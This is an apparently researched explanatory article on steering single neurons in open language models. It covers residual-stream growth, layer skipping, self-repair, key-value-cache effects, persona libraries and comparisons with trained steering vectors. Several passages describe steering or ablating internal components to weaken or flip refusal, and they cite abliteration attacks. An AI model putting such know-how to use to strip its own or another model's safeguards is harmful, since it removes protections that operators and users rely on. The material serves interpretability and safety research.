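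Researchers can measure the combined effect of all these routes without separating them. Elie's *J-space, open models* describes one way to do this, the J-lens. Researchers nudge the stream at one layer, record how the final layer's stream moves, and average over many positions and prompts. The resulting matrix converts a write in that layer into its typical effect on the token scores. It covers only small pushes, because a large push can open the gates of later neurons that a small one leaves closed.

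Liu argues that single neurons control behaviour mostly indirectly. In this account, a neuron slightly changes the residual stream, and later layers, rather than the neuron itself, turn that change into a behaviour they can already produce, such as refusing or writing in Chinese. The neuron that makes Llama multiply is a partial exception, since it also writes directly along the direction that separates the two answers. Liu bases this account on only a handful of neurons.

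Later layers can respond appropriately to an earlier neuron's output only if its direction still means the same thing when it reaches them. Some previous research suggested that it might not, because models seemed to represent concepts differently from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by taking the vector that a neuron would add in its own layer and adding it in other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a layer far from the neuron can use it without the layers in between having to translate it.

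The vector a neuron adds to the residual stream can keep its meaning but lose strength. The same vector makes up a smaller share of the stream when the stream's norm is larger, and a vector added in a later layer has fewer blocks after it.

### The stream grows and the write does not

Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, and one of its neurons adds a vector of length 5 to the residual stream, at right angles to the stream's current vector. RMSNorm rescales every vector it receives to a length of 64 before applying its learned constants.

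| | Stream of length 20 | Stream of length 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Write as a share of the stream | 25% | 2.5% |
| Rotation of the stream | 14° | 1.4° |
| Control coordinate | 0.24 | 0.025 |
| Size of the write in the normalized copy | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| Write needed for a coordinate of 0.45 | 10 | 101 |

In the longer stream, the next block receives about a tenth as much of the neuron's write. The block's learned constants and weights may offset some of this reduction by amplifying the coordinates that the neuron writes to.

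The length of the stream varies about tenfold across layers in Liu's models, so the two columns could be an early and a late layer of the same model. If the early write stays unchanged while the stream grows from 20 to 200, it also ends up at 2.5% of the stream, and the two writes have equally small direct effects on the output. The early write still has an advantage because many blocks received it while it was a large share of their input.

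Some growth in length is unavoidable when every block adds to the same vector. If 64 blocks each add a vector of length 1, the result has length 8 when the vectors are all at right angles to one another and length 64 when they all point the same way. *LayerRoPE* (2026) cites work on "Attention Residuals" in which the length grows in proportion to the number of layers, as in the second case.

Later layers could keep up with the growing residual stream by adding longer vectors, but Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most developers use in training, discourages this. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) also cites weight decay to explain why late layers contribute so little, and adds that larger late outputs would make the stream grow even faster.

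*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the stream's length also has a large effect on gradients. In the example above, the effect of each added unit of write and the gradient both fall by a factor of ten. The gradient-based scores described earlier therefore tend to be lower for late neurons, unless later blocks amplify those neurons' writes or their write vectors are longer.

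Some newer designs change the residual stream. Attention Residuals replace the plain sum with a learned combination of earlier layers' outputs, which keeps the stream's magnitude bounded, and Hyper-Connections use several parallel streams. A neuron's contribution would fade differently in such models, so measurements of single neurons in current Llama and Qwen models may not apply to them.

### What happens when a model skips a layer

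Csordás and colleagues measured how much layers depend on one another in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school math problems.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each layer's output relative to that of the residual stream is fairly steady through the first half of the network. It drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. The direction of the outputs changes at about the same depth. For much of the first half, outputs tend to point against the existing stream and erase part of it. In the second half, they tend to point along the stream and strengthen it. Later layers may therefore erase more of what an early layer adds than of what a late layer adds.

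Next they ran the model with one layer skipped, so it added nothing, and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. If a later layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) after the skip, the difference has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the relative change is 0.6. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts so that layers that matter only occasionally would still show up.

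Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of a model changed the outputs of later layers a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet late layers mattered about as much as early ones for predicting the current token. The researchers conclude that late layers mostly make separate adjustments to the next-token probabilities instead of building on each other's results.

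In another version, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a late layer then had almost no effect, apart from a few special layers near the very end. The pattern differed somewhat between models:

| Model | Outputs of late layers, relative to the stream | Effect of skipping a late layer on future tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B | Much smaller than in the first half, except in the last few layers | Very small |
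| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Steadier across depth | Small, but the contrast with early layers is weaker |
| Qwen3 32B | Larger than those of early layers | Small |

Qwen3 32B is also unusual in its first half, where the early layers seem to add information to the residual stream without building on what other layers computed at earlier tokens. A single later layer then combines much of the information from earlier tokens. In the instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B, every layer mattered somewhat more for future tokens than in the base model, but the difference between the model's two halves remained.

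A related experiment replaced the whole residual stream at one token with an uninformative average, from a chosen layer onward. On an arithmetic problem, starting the replacement in the first half of Llama 3.1 8B changed the answer's probabilities, but starting it in the second half had little effect. The necessary information from earlier tokens had apparently been transferred by the middle of the network. Qwen models kept using that information through more of their layers.

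Given these results, a late neuron that writes only at a prompt token should have almost no effect on the answer, because later tokens take little from that part of the stream. If it writes at the token where the model is choosing its next word, it can change that word and, as a result, the rest of the reply. The harmless neurons behind the switches to Chinese and to multiplication are both in the second half of their networks, and Liu keeps steering them while the model generates its reply.

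Skipping a layer is also a much bigger change than switching off a neuron, because in Llama 3.1 70B it removes the writes of more than 28,000 neurons and a whole attention block. If later layers barely change their output in response, they will probably not change it much when one late neuron loses its ordinary activation. This doesn't apply to steering, which can make a single neuron's write larger than the entire residual stream. The sample was also small, and earlier studies had found models unusually sensitive to missing layers in mathematics.

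### Three ways steering can fail

Liu identifies three reasons why pushing a neuron can fail to control a behaviour:

- The text collapses before the behaviour flips.
- The write comes so late, beyond about 90% of the network's depth, that too few layers remain to act on it.
- A normalization step after the MLP limits how far the neuron can move the stream.

The normalization limit is the one described earlier for Gemma. Because Gemma rescales the MLP's output to a roughly fixed length, a neuron can at most take over the whole of that output. Suppose the fixed length is 5, the stream has length 26, and the layer's other neurons together write a vector of length 10 at right angles to both the stream and v:

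| Length of the neuron's write before rescaling | Its length after rescaling | Other neurons' writes after rescaling | Control coordinate | Coordinate without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 4.98 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Beyond a certain point, raising the activation only shrinks the other neurons' share of the MLP's output and doesn't move the stream any further. The example reproduces Liu's measured maximum of 0.19, which implies that the MLP's output was at most about a fifth as long as the stream. Gemma's text stayed coherent at this limit, even though the pinned neuron had presumably displaced most of the layer's other output. That fits the general finding that language models still work fairly well after losing a middle layer.

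Liu also counts Gemma as a model whose text collapses before the behaviour flips, because its ceiling of about 0.3 is below the usual trigger for refusal in other models. But no one has measured a refusal trigger in Gemma, because the behaviour never flipped.

The evidence that some writes come too late is weaker. It rests on two Qwen neurons for which the model's text collapsed, at coordinates of 0.46 and 0.27, without any change in refusal. A Llama neuron even closer to the end of its network did flip refusal while the text stayed coherent, so a late position alone does not rule out control.

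The low ceilings also suggest that these two late writes did have an effect, since they ruined the text with a smaller rotation than most neurons need. One likely reason is that a write with few blocks after it acts mainly by the direct route, which promotes the same tokens whatever the prompt is. If so, too few layers follow the write to turn it into a coherent change of behaviour. But Liu's measurements do not clearly distinguish such a neuron from one whose text collapsed before it reached its trigger.

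### Does a larger budget favour late layers?

Liu reports that the trigger is lowest (about 0.4) near the middle of the network and higher towards both ends. This would make sense if later layers erased more of what early neurons write, and if late neurons had too few layers after them. Liu also claims that control is concentrated in late layers, because the coherence budget grows with depth and gives a neuron more room to flip a behaviour before the text collapses.

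The second claim does not follow from Liu's own formula. The budget is the length of the stream divided by the length of the write vector, and a larger budget raises the doses for the trigger and the ceiling by the same factor. Take a trigger of 0.45, a ceiling of 0.83 and a write vector of length 1:

| | Stream of length 20 | Stream of length 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence budget | 20 | 200 |
| Dose at the trigger | 10 | 101 |
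| Dose at the ceiling | 30 | 298 |
| Ceiling dose divided by trigger dose | 3 | 3 |

The window spans more units of activation in the longer stream, but it is no wider in relative terms. If the budget grows faster than the neuron's ordinary activations, those activations make up a smaller fraction of the trigger dose. For example, an activation of 5 is half the trigger dose in the shorter stream and a twentieth of it in the longer one.

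A larger budget does matter when a researcher uses the same dose at every layer. A dose of 50 would ruin the text in the shorter stream and have no visible effect in the longer one, even if both neurons had equally wide windows.

Late layers could still have an advantage if their triggers were lower or their ceilings higher. Liu's 13 held-out refusal neurons outside Gemma are a rough test of this:

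| Position in the network | Neurons | Average ceiling | Average trigger | Range of triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | one neuron only |
| Just past the middle | 4 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.31 to 0.70 |
| Around three-quarters | 5 | 0.72 | 0.50 (four neurons) | 0.22 to 0.67 |
| Last eighth | 3 | 0.39 | not measured | not measured |

The ceilings fall with depth, steeply near the end, whereas a late-layer advantage would require them to rise. In Liu's separate measurements on random neurons, the collapse coefficient also declines somewhat with depth.

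The U shape is hard to see in these numbers. Its left side consists of a single neuron. On the right, the average trigger rises only from 0.47 to 0.50, or falls to 0.43 with the later, corrected measurement for one neuron. (The same correction raises that group's average ceiling to 0.78.) Triggers vary far more among neurons at similar depths than between depths. The neurons also come from several different models, so the rows differ in more than depth.

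These data are therefore compatible with fairly similar windows across the middle and later layers, followed by a sharp loss near the end. They do not support the idea that a growing budget makes late neurons easier to control.

### When later layers make up for a missing part

Later layers can also hide the effect of switching off, or ablating, an earlier component by partly restoring the output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) calls this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023, after finding that layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, compensated for one another.

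Researchers can measure how the remaining components respond to an ablation by comparing the model's actual output with the output it would have had if those components had kept writing what they wrote before. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) does this for attention heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve information from earlier in the text. After the ten most important heads were ablated, the answer margin was 0.97 higher than it would have been if the other components had not responded. The response therefore restored about a fifth of the ordinary margin, which was about 4.6.

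Changes in the remaining attention heads and MLP blocks supplied 0.51 of the 0.97. Another 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the answer and had less to suppress once the retrieval heads were gone. The last 0.14 probably came from normalization.

Normalization can produce this effect without any other component changing its output. Suppose the ablated part writes (3, 0), everything else writes (0, 4), and the answer's score is the sum of the two entries divided by the vector's length. The intact score is 7 / 5 = 1.4. After the ablation, the entries sum to 4, and dividing by the old length would give 0.8, a loss of 0.6. But the length has also fallen to 4, so the score is 1.0, and normalization has restored a third of that loss.

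This can hardly matter for one ordinary neuron. If the neuron's output is 2.5% as long as the residual stream and at right angles to the rest of it, removing that output shortens the stream by only about 0.03%. So if later layers compensate for the loss of a single neuron, other components must be responsible.

Some of these components may be neurons themselves. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarizes work by Rushing and Nanda, who attribute self-repair partly to normalization and partly to a small number of "anti-erasure" neurons. If a neuron normally erases part of what an earlier component writes, removing that component leaves the neuron less to erase, so the model's output changes less than the size of the removed contribution would suggest.

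*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much apparent repair is of this type, and that the opposition exists before anyone damages the model. Suppose one head raises the answer margin by 4 and a later "counterweight" always takes away a quarter of that, leaving 3. If a researcher removes the first head, the counterweight has nothing to oppose, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 4. No component took over the missing head's job, even though a quarter of the damage appears to have been repaired. On the Mary and John task described earlier, the seven heads that followed the predicted relationship were all counterweights.

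The GPT-2 XL results suggest that counterweights are only part of the explanation. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of the response, and the other components contributed more. With twenty or more heads ablated, the other components contributed at least twice as much as reduced suppression did. However, their contribution is a net figure, so it may include some opposition that the analysis did not identify.

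A counterweight that cancels a quarter of a head's normal output would probably also cancel part of an extra push from steering in the same direction. A backup component that activates only when something is missing would offset an ablation but not necessarily a push. This could be one reason, along with the much larger size of the push, why steering a neuron changes an answer when zeroing it does not.

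Compensation also complicates the comparison with random neurons. In the MambaVision study, which used an image model, the amount of compensation depended on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the change. If language models behave the same way, ablating important neurons could cause more compensation than an equally large change to random ones. The difference in effect would then understate how much the model normally relies on the important neurons.

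For refusal, the evidence is indirect. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that disabling the attention block of any single layer other than the first left refusal nearly unchanged in a 14-billion-parameter model, but the study did not test MLP blocks. Other layers may have compensated for the disabled block, or many layers may carry the refusal signal all along.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), ablating 250 refusal-related features in a Gemma 2 model often turned an explicit refusal into a softer deflection. On prompts about the model itself, explicit refusals fell from 65% to 40% of replies in one condition, while deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Counting only phrases such as "I cannot" would have overstated the change. Later layers could have compensated for the ablation, or the ablation could have removed only part of the refusal signal, and these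 percentages are consistent with either explanation.

To measure directly how much of a single neuron's contribution later layers replace, a researcher would ablate the neuron twice on the same refused prompts, once letting later blocks respond normally and once holding their outputs at the original values, then compare the results. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published this test for refusal. Models can learn to compensate for larger losses, however. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites a training method that teaches models to rebuild refusal after the refusal direction is removed, which cut the success rate of such attacks by about 95%.

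## How an effect grows, fades or persists over generated tokens

Pushing on one neuron while the model generates one token can change the computation for every later token in the reply. The size of this change depends on how the effect reaches later tokens and how long the researcher keeps pushing. The measured effect also depends on the rollout horizon, which is the number of generated tokens included in the measurement. A neuron that appears to have no effect over one token can appear decisive over ten.

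### Two routes to later tokens

One route runs through attention. At each token, every attention head computes a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream. The program running the model stores these vectors in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. At a later token, the head computes a query vector q, compares it with the stored keys kⱼ and averages the stored values vⱼ:

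output = Σ wⱼ vⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

A push at one token changes the keys and values that later layers compute there, and these altered vectors stay in the cache for the rest of the reply. Suppose the push raises one entry of a value vector from 1 to 5. If an attention head at a later token gives that position a weight of 0.25, the same entry of the head's output rises by 1. If the head's attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens, the weight is 0.01 and the entry rises by only 0.04.

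The other route is through the generated text. If the push changes which token the model picks, that token becomes part of the input to every later run. The two routes often operate together, so separating them takes a special experiment.

A neuron adds its output to the residual stream after its layer's attention block, so it can change attention keys and values only in later layers. A neuron in the last layer can't change any, so it can affect later tokens only by changing the text generated before them.

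This limit helps explain a result from Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*. They pushed the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B toward a persona at every generated token, in one of two late layers. By the next token, the stream in that layer had moved back by 0.98 to 1.00 times the size of the push, in nearly the opposite direction, so the pushes never built up. They describe this as the model resetting itself, but the architecture alone would produce nearly the same result, without any active resistance. The model computes the stream afresh at every token, and a push in one layer can reach the same layer at the next token only by changing the text.

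Researchers use three schedules, which differ in what acts on the later tokens:

| Schedule | What acts on tokens after the first push |
|---|---|
| One position | The altered keys and values at that position, and any change in the text |
| Throughout the reply | A new push at every token, altered keys and values at every pushed position, and any change in the text |
| Released partway | The same as above until the release, then only the stored keys and values and the text |

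Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that steering throughout a reply is hard to tune because the effects can compound across layers and tokens. They instead changed the cached keys and values once, after the model had read the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, this raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 74.3% to 79.3%, compared with 74.2% under ordinary steering. Accuracy fell slightly on grade-school mathematics. The results show that changing the keys and values used in attention can affect a reply, but because the method changes them in every layer, they don't show that one neuron could do much this way.

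### One neuron and one shared digit

To test the attention route for a single neuron, a researcher has to keep the text the same. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found a case where this happens naturally. Asked for a number between 1 and 30, Qwen3-4B answered 17, writing one digit at a time. When they raised one neuron's activation at the last position before the answer, the model wrote 15, so the first digit stayed the same and only the second changed.

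Both answers begin with 1, and the push ended before the model processed that digit. The text was therefore identical when the model chose the second digit, so only the stored keys and values could carry the difference. Huang and Liu traced part of this difference by replacing the outputs of attention heads in a later layer while the model processed the 1. Replacing one head's output changed the answer back to 17, and so did replacing the outputs of the other heads together.

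They chose this case because the answer changed. Across 18 versions of the prompt, pushing the neuron always lowered the odds of 17 against 15, but typically by only about a quarter. A change of that size flips the answer only when the two numbers are almost equally likely. On a new prompt, the neuron still had an effect by this route, but the model answered 17 every time.

Replacing much more of the cache has a larger effect. Sun and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to speak as a terse nurse, then replaced the keys and values in 12 middle layers with those from a run where it spoke as an anxious coding student. The replies took on the student's typical phrases, while the same replacement in early layers had almost no such effect. The replacement cache also contained traces of what the student had already written, so this experiment doesn't separate the two routes. In a control with identical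 text in both runs, the model's internal state still shifted toward the student. The study covers only one pair of personas, with ten short replies per condition.

### When the two harmless switches appear

Steering a single neuron can switch Llama-3.1-8B from addition to multiplication, and steering another can switch Qwen3-4B from English to Chinese. Liu timed both switches, steering the neuron continuously while the model generated text. The onset is the smallest number of generated tokens within which at least half the prompts show the switch.

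The arithmetic switch took eight tokens to appear. It did not appear within the first six tokens for any prompt at any of 13 doses. Raising the dose did not make it appear sooner, and above the collapse ceiling it did not appear at all.

Liu concludes that the switch is absent from the first next-token probabilities and develops as the model writes. However, the scoring also imposes a minimum number of tokens, because a reply counts as a switch only if it contains the product, and "3 × 4 = 12" takes several tokens to reach the 12. The output may have turned toward multiplication earlier, for instance at the × sign.

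The language switch appeared at the first token throughout most of the neuron's window, but took much longer near the trigger. As the control coordinate rose from 0.20 to 0.28, the onset fell from 96 tokens to 24, 8, 3 and then 1. Below about 0.18, the model kept writing English. Liu used 12 prompts, and the onsets near the trigger are uncertain.

A simple model shows why a slightly weaker push could take so much longer. Suppose the push has a fixed chance p of tipping the reply into Chinese at each token, and the reply then stays in Chinese. The share of replies that have switched by token n is

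1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An onset of 96 tokens corresponds to a per-token chance, p, of about 0.7%, an onset of 8 to about 8%, and an onset of 1 to at least 50%. Liu used greedy decoding, which is not random, so p here is how often the model reaches a token where Chinese and English are nearly tied. A weak push can change the language only at these near-ties, and a longer reply contains more of them.

The trigger therefore depends on the horizon, or how many tokens the researcher reads. For the language neuron, it is about 0.28 at one token and about 0.20 at 96, a dose about 30% smaller. A search for neurons that checks only the next token could find the language neuron but would miss the arithmetic one, so Liu recommends matching the horizon of the search to the behaviour. This matters for refusal too, because a reply can stop refusing in its first words while any actionable content comes much later.

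### After the push stops

Liu also stopped pushing partway through the replies. The arithmetic switch then mostly reverted, to a rate of 8% to 33%, while the language switch mostly persisted, at 83% to 100%.

The model could have kept writing in Chinese because of the altered keys and values in the cache or because its reply already contained Chinese text. To test whether the text was enough, Liu started the model's reply in Chinese without pushing the neuron. The model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with 0 of 12 when the reply had its usual opening. The text alone can therefore keep the model writing in Chinese, though the altered keys and values may also contribute.

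Chinese text is strong evidence that the next word will also be Chinese. The arithmetic switch did not last, perhaps because one product is weaker evidence that the next calculation will also be multiplication, and the prompt still contains a plus sign.

For refusal, whether the effect lasted depended on the neuron. When the push on one Llama neuron ended early, the model went back to refusing, but the effect of pushing a Qwen neuron persisted. Liu mapped how the harmless switches depend on the strength of the push and the length of the reply, but did not map the duration of the push in the same way.

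### One push or many

Most evidence on how long steering must last comes from directions fitted to data, not from neurons. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered four Qwen and OLMo models on five tasks, including refusal, sentiment and the format of answers to mathematics problems. Steering only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. It also reduced accuracy on other tasks less. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering.

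They also worked out how much stronger a single push has to be to replace several weaker ones. Suppose a researcher adds λ × r to the stream at each position in a set S, where r is the steering direction. If the attention weights stay the same, the effect on an attention head's output is proportional to λ times the total attention on those positions. Adding β × r at only one of them, position j, has the same effect if

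β = λ × (total attention on S) / (attention on j)

If five positions each get a tenth of the attention, a push at only one of them must be five times as strong to have the same effect as pushing all five. This calculation covers one attention head at one later token. It leaves out changes in the attention weights and the text, so it cannot determine the best strength for a whole reply.

An early push influenced the format of the answer even though the model writes a long solution first. Zhu and Zhu point out that their experiments don't show whether the stored vectors or the text carried the effect.

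A study of refusal seems to show the opposite, that the effect of a single push fades and only repeated pushes work. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and refuses harmful requests less reliably in Indian languages than in English. They computed a harm direction by subtracting the average residual stream on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, then added it partway through the network.

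In a single run, this raised the log-probability of a refusal token by 1.70, as estimated from the stream at that layer. The increase was 1.62 two layers later and 0.62 four layers later. At the output, the log-probability was 1.31 lower than without the push. By Kompella and Mahajan's own figures, the effect had barely shrunk after two layers and most of the loss came more than four layers after the push, though they describe it as fading within about two layers.

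With the direction added at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%) and 4% of harmless requests. With a random direction of the same length, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. All the interventions in the study make the model refuse more.

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the refusal develops as the model generates text, not in a single run. This is plausible for a model that reasons in writing, since each push can change the reasoning that later tokens depend on. But the two experiments differ in what they measure as well as in the number of pushes. The single-run test measures one refusal token, whose probability at the output was about e⁻³⁸ without the push, so a refusal was very unlikely at that point. A fairer comparison would be to push once and then let the model write a full reply.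 Zhu and Zhu's results suggest that one push might sometimes be enough. Kompella and Mahajan also tested repeated pushes in only one reasoning model.

Within one run, other directions also have to stay in the residual stream for many layers to keep their effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes experiments that added a vector at one layer of a Qwen or Llama model and subtracted it at a later layer, leaving in place everything the layers in between had computed. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the effect on the task unless it was done late in the network. Before that point, the layers in between had not produced a change that could last without the vector.

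Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, compared one correction with several by replacing the whole residual stream in one layer, a much larger change than a push along one direction. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and prompts that it sometimes completes correctly and sometimes not. For example, it completes "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with either Naypyidaw (correct) or Yangon. Akarlar copied the stream from a correct run into a wrong one, or the reverse, starting just after the first generated token. There were 24 trials for each condition:

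| Generated tokens patched | Wrong replies corrected | Correct replies made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Four | 33.3% | 75.0% |

A one-token patch, applied in the layer that worked best for each purpose, corrected a wrong reply 33.3% of the time and made a correct reply wrong 87.5% of the time. Akarlar concludes that a model starts hallucinating easily but needs a sustained correction to stop.

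The evidence for the second part is weak. Patching four tokens instead of one raised the number of corrected replies from 3 to 8 out of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17 on Fisher's exact test). One-token patches in the same layer corrected 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of replies in different parts of the study, a spread almost as large as the claimed effect.

The contrast between correcting and corrupting is uncertain too. Akarlar compares both rates with the 10.4% of unpatched replies that were correct. Corruption should instead be compared with how often a reply that starts correctly goes wrong without a patch. Also, the wrong reply may already contain "Yangon" by the time of the patch, which makes correction harder because the patch changes the stream but leaves that word in place.

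Steering can stop working partway through a reply even when it is applied throughout. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) used sparse-autoencoder features to steer Llama-3.3-70B off topic. In 3.8% of cases, the model interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering continued. Smaller models did this less often.

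### A large local effect that did not last

Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, found a large gap between the effect of sets of neurons on one token and the effect of a lasting edit. Reasoning models often keep writing after reaching an answer, and Qi and Jiang looked for neurons that contribute to this. They used a version of Qwen3-8B in which they had pruned 30% of the weights (set them to zero).

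They selected 256 neurons in the last eight layers that promote further writing after a correct answer, excluding any that help complete the answer itself. Locally, zeroing these neurons lowered the score margin between continuing and stopping by 12.9 more than zeroing the same number of random neurons (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 14.5). This difference multiplies the odds of stopping, relative to the most likely alternative, by roughly 390,000.

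Qi and Jiang then tried to shorten replies with a permanent edit that restored some individual pruned weights and removed others. On 128 held-out prompts, the edit shortened replies by an average of 173 tokens. On 512 prompts, the average reduction was only 18 tokens, with a 95% interval from −61 to 98, and was no better than that from a random exchange of weights. The edit shortened replies that were already long but lengthened the others. Another edit, which protected whole neurons, made replies 170 tokens longer on average.

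Neither edit is the same as zeroing the 256 neurons throughout a reply, so the shrinking result does not directly measure what that would do. Qi and Jiang also left activation changes in place during generation, which redirected the text that followed. They suggest that a neuron may support needless repetition at one token and useful checking at another, and that small changes in token probabilities can redirect the rest of a reply. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

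Their final method uses the neurons only for a test. Once the model has stated an answer, the program zeroes the 256 neurons for one token and compares the effect on stopping with the effect of zeroing random neurons. It then discards the altered run and either accepts the answer or continues from the untouched cache, so the test changes neither the stored keys and values nor the text. On 512 replies to held-out mathematics problems, this reduced reasoning tokens by 2.6% after accounting for the tests, and all 428 answers that were correct without the method remained correct.

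## What happens when neurons are pushed one at a time, and whether they are the right unit

Researchers steered most of the neurons described so far because they already suspected those neurons had an effect, so the results can't show how common powerful neurons are. The *Neuron Persona Library* (October 2026) pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons alone, once up and once down, and asked the model "Who are you?"

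Without a push, the model answers that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies given under a push, or 3.9%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron made it answer "I am a smallpox virus." Each neuron accounts for two replies, so these claims come from between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons, or about 4% to 8% of the total. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

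### How strong the pushes were

Each push is α times the stream's typical length, and α is the ratio g in the formula for the control coordinate. The coordinate is therefore α / √(1 + α²) when the write vector is at right angles to the stream. The square of the coordinate is the neuron's share of the new stream's squared length.

| Push, in stream lengths | Control coordinate | Rotation of the stream | Neuron's share of the squared length |
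|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 27° | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 37° | 36% |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 45° | 50% |
| 1.25 | 0.78 | 51° | 61% |

All of these pushes are large. The weakest reaches 0.45, the level that typically triggered refusal in Liu's experiments. At the strongest, the neuron contributes more to the next block's input than the prompt and all the earlier layers combined. Ordinary activations rarely come close to this, so the library shows what neurons can do when forced but provides little evidence about what they do in normal use.

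The makers tried a strength of 1.25 first, moved down a step only if the reply was incoherent, and kept the strongest coherent reply. They generated 1,891,603 replies, about a million more than the number of pushes. Each push allowed at most three retries, so at least 38% of the pushes must have produced incoherent text at full strength. This roughly fits Liu's measurements on the related Qwen3-4B, where text collapsed at 1.37 stream lengths on average, with wide variation between neurons.

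Because of this procedure, the share of pushes that could produce a persona at some strength may be higher than 3.9%. If a neuron produced a persona at 0.75 and a coherent off-topic reply at 1.25, the library would list it as off topic. The library would also miss a neuron that produces a persona only below a coordinate of 0.45. It doesn't show the minimum strength needed either, since a neuron listed with a persona at 1.25 might have produced one with a weaker push.

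### What the personas are evidence of

The makers list several limits. They used one prompt, and a neuron may act differently on others. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, assigned all the labels, and no human checked them. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies change when only the batch, the group of inputs that the hardware processes together, changes. The batch's layout can slightly alter how numbers are rounded, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The makers reran 580 clear personas in three batch layouts, and 536 (92%) reproduced, but clear personas are probably the most stable.

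A bigger gap is that the published method includes no pushes along random directions. Liu's random neurons with matched budgets never made a model multiply or write Chinese, but those behaviours are much more specific than "any identity other than an AI". Without a random baseline, we can't tell whether 3.9% is more than arbitrary pushes of the same length would produce.

The question also makes personas easy to produce, because almost any noun can follow "I am". A neuron whose output directly promotes words about disease could be enough to make the model call itself a virus, without later layers having to turn that output into a complicated change of behaviour. Making the model refuse or comply throughout a whole reply is a harder test.

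Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?* is a smaller repeat that builds on the Qwen library, which it credits to Joshua Fonseca Rivera. Breen used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, and began with 400 random neurons, ten from each layer, before searching further in the layers that looked promising. Baselines matter even more here because Talkie often answers as a historical person or a member of some profession without being pushed, so a count of its personas doesn't measure the effect of pushing. Breen treats a surprising reply as a lead for further work and warns that a reply's label does not establish the neuron's function.

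Choosing prompts can mislead in the same way as choosing neurons. In *These neurons control territorial claims*, Benson shows 14 single neurons in Qwen3.5-4B that change which country the model assigns a territory to. Benson chose the prompts to make each neuron's influence visible, so the examples show that such effects exist but not how often they occur.

### Neurons against trained methods

Most tools for steering a model or detecting a concept inside it must be fitted to training data. A useful test of neurons is therefore whether they can match these tools.

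Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, set up a benchmark for such tools on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each task. They tested several kinds of trained direction:

- A difference-in-means vector is one average residual stream minus another, like Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction.
- A linear probe is a direction fitted so that its dot product with the stream separates the two groups of texts.
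- A supervised steering vector is fitted so that adding it makes example replies containing the concept more probable.

Another language model gave each steered reply three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is their harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so gibberish scores 0 even if it mentions the concept often. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

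As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained tools in open-weight models. They used no labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions of it, and J-lens estimates of what it writes. For detection, they used the neuron's activation as the signal.

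The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their write vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did. This is impressive for vectors that nobody fitted to the task, although trained steering was not a very high standard in 2025. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, prompting the model beat every steering method.

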